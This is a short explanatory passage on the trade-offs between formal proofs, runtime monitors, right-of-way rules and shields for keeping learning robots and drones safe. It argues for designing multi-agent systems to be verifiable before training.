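It is difficult to get a proof that is always correct, works for large teams and leaves the agents free to learn. At the crossing, a proof that covers everything B might learn forces A to wait. A monitor leaves both robots free and needs little computation, but its alarm usually comes after a collision. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes this as the usual trade-off in runtime monitoring, which scales well but gives weaker guarantees.

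A right-of-way rule makes a simple and lasting proof possible by taking one choice away from B. This supports the view that engineers should design some systems to be verifiable from the start, instead of training them first and trying to verify them later. Baheri and Wei do this by attaching their certificate to the agent's interface, which stays the same when the model changes. The drone teams are another example, since decision trees copied the networks much more accurately when the drones could send only a fixed set of messages.

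A restriction may rule out good behaviour as well as bad. The safest filter that Baheri and Wei describe stops the agent before it does anything. Weight ranges can also limit what an agent learns, and Anisimov and colleagues saw a modest drop in performance on the new task in their largest grid. Designers may also fail to foresee a danger, so a verifiable system still needs to monitor the assumptions behind its proof.

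When one organisation controls all the agents, there is a strong case for restricting them before training, because the proof can still hold after further learning. A city cannot use shields to restrict what pedestrians do, but it can sometimes redesign the places where they meet robots. A footbridge over the robots' lane keeps the two apart without any model of how either behaves, though pedestrians have to walk further.
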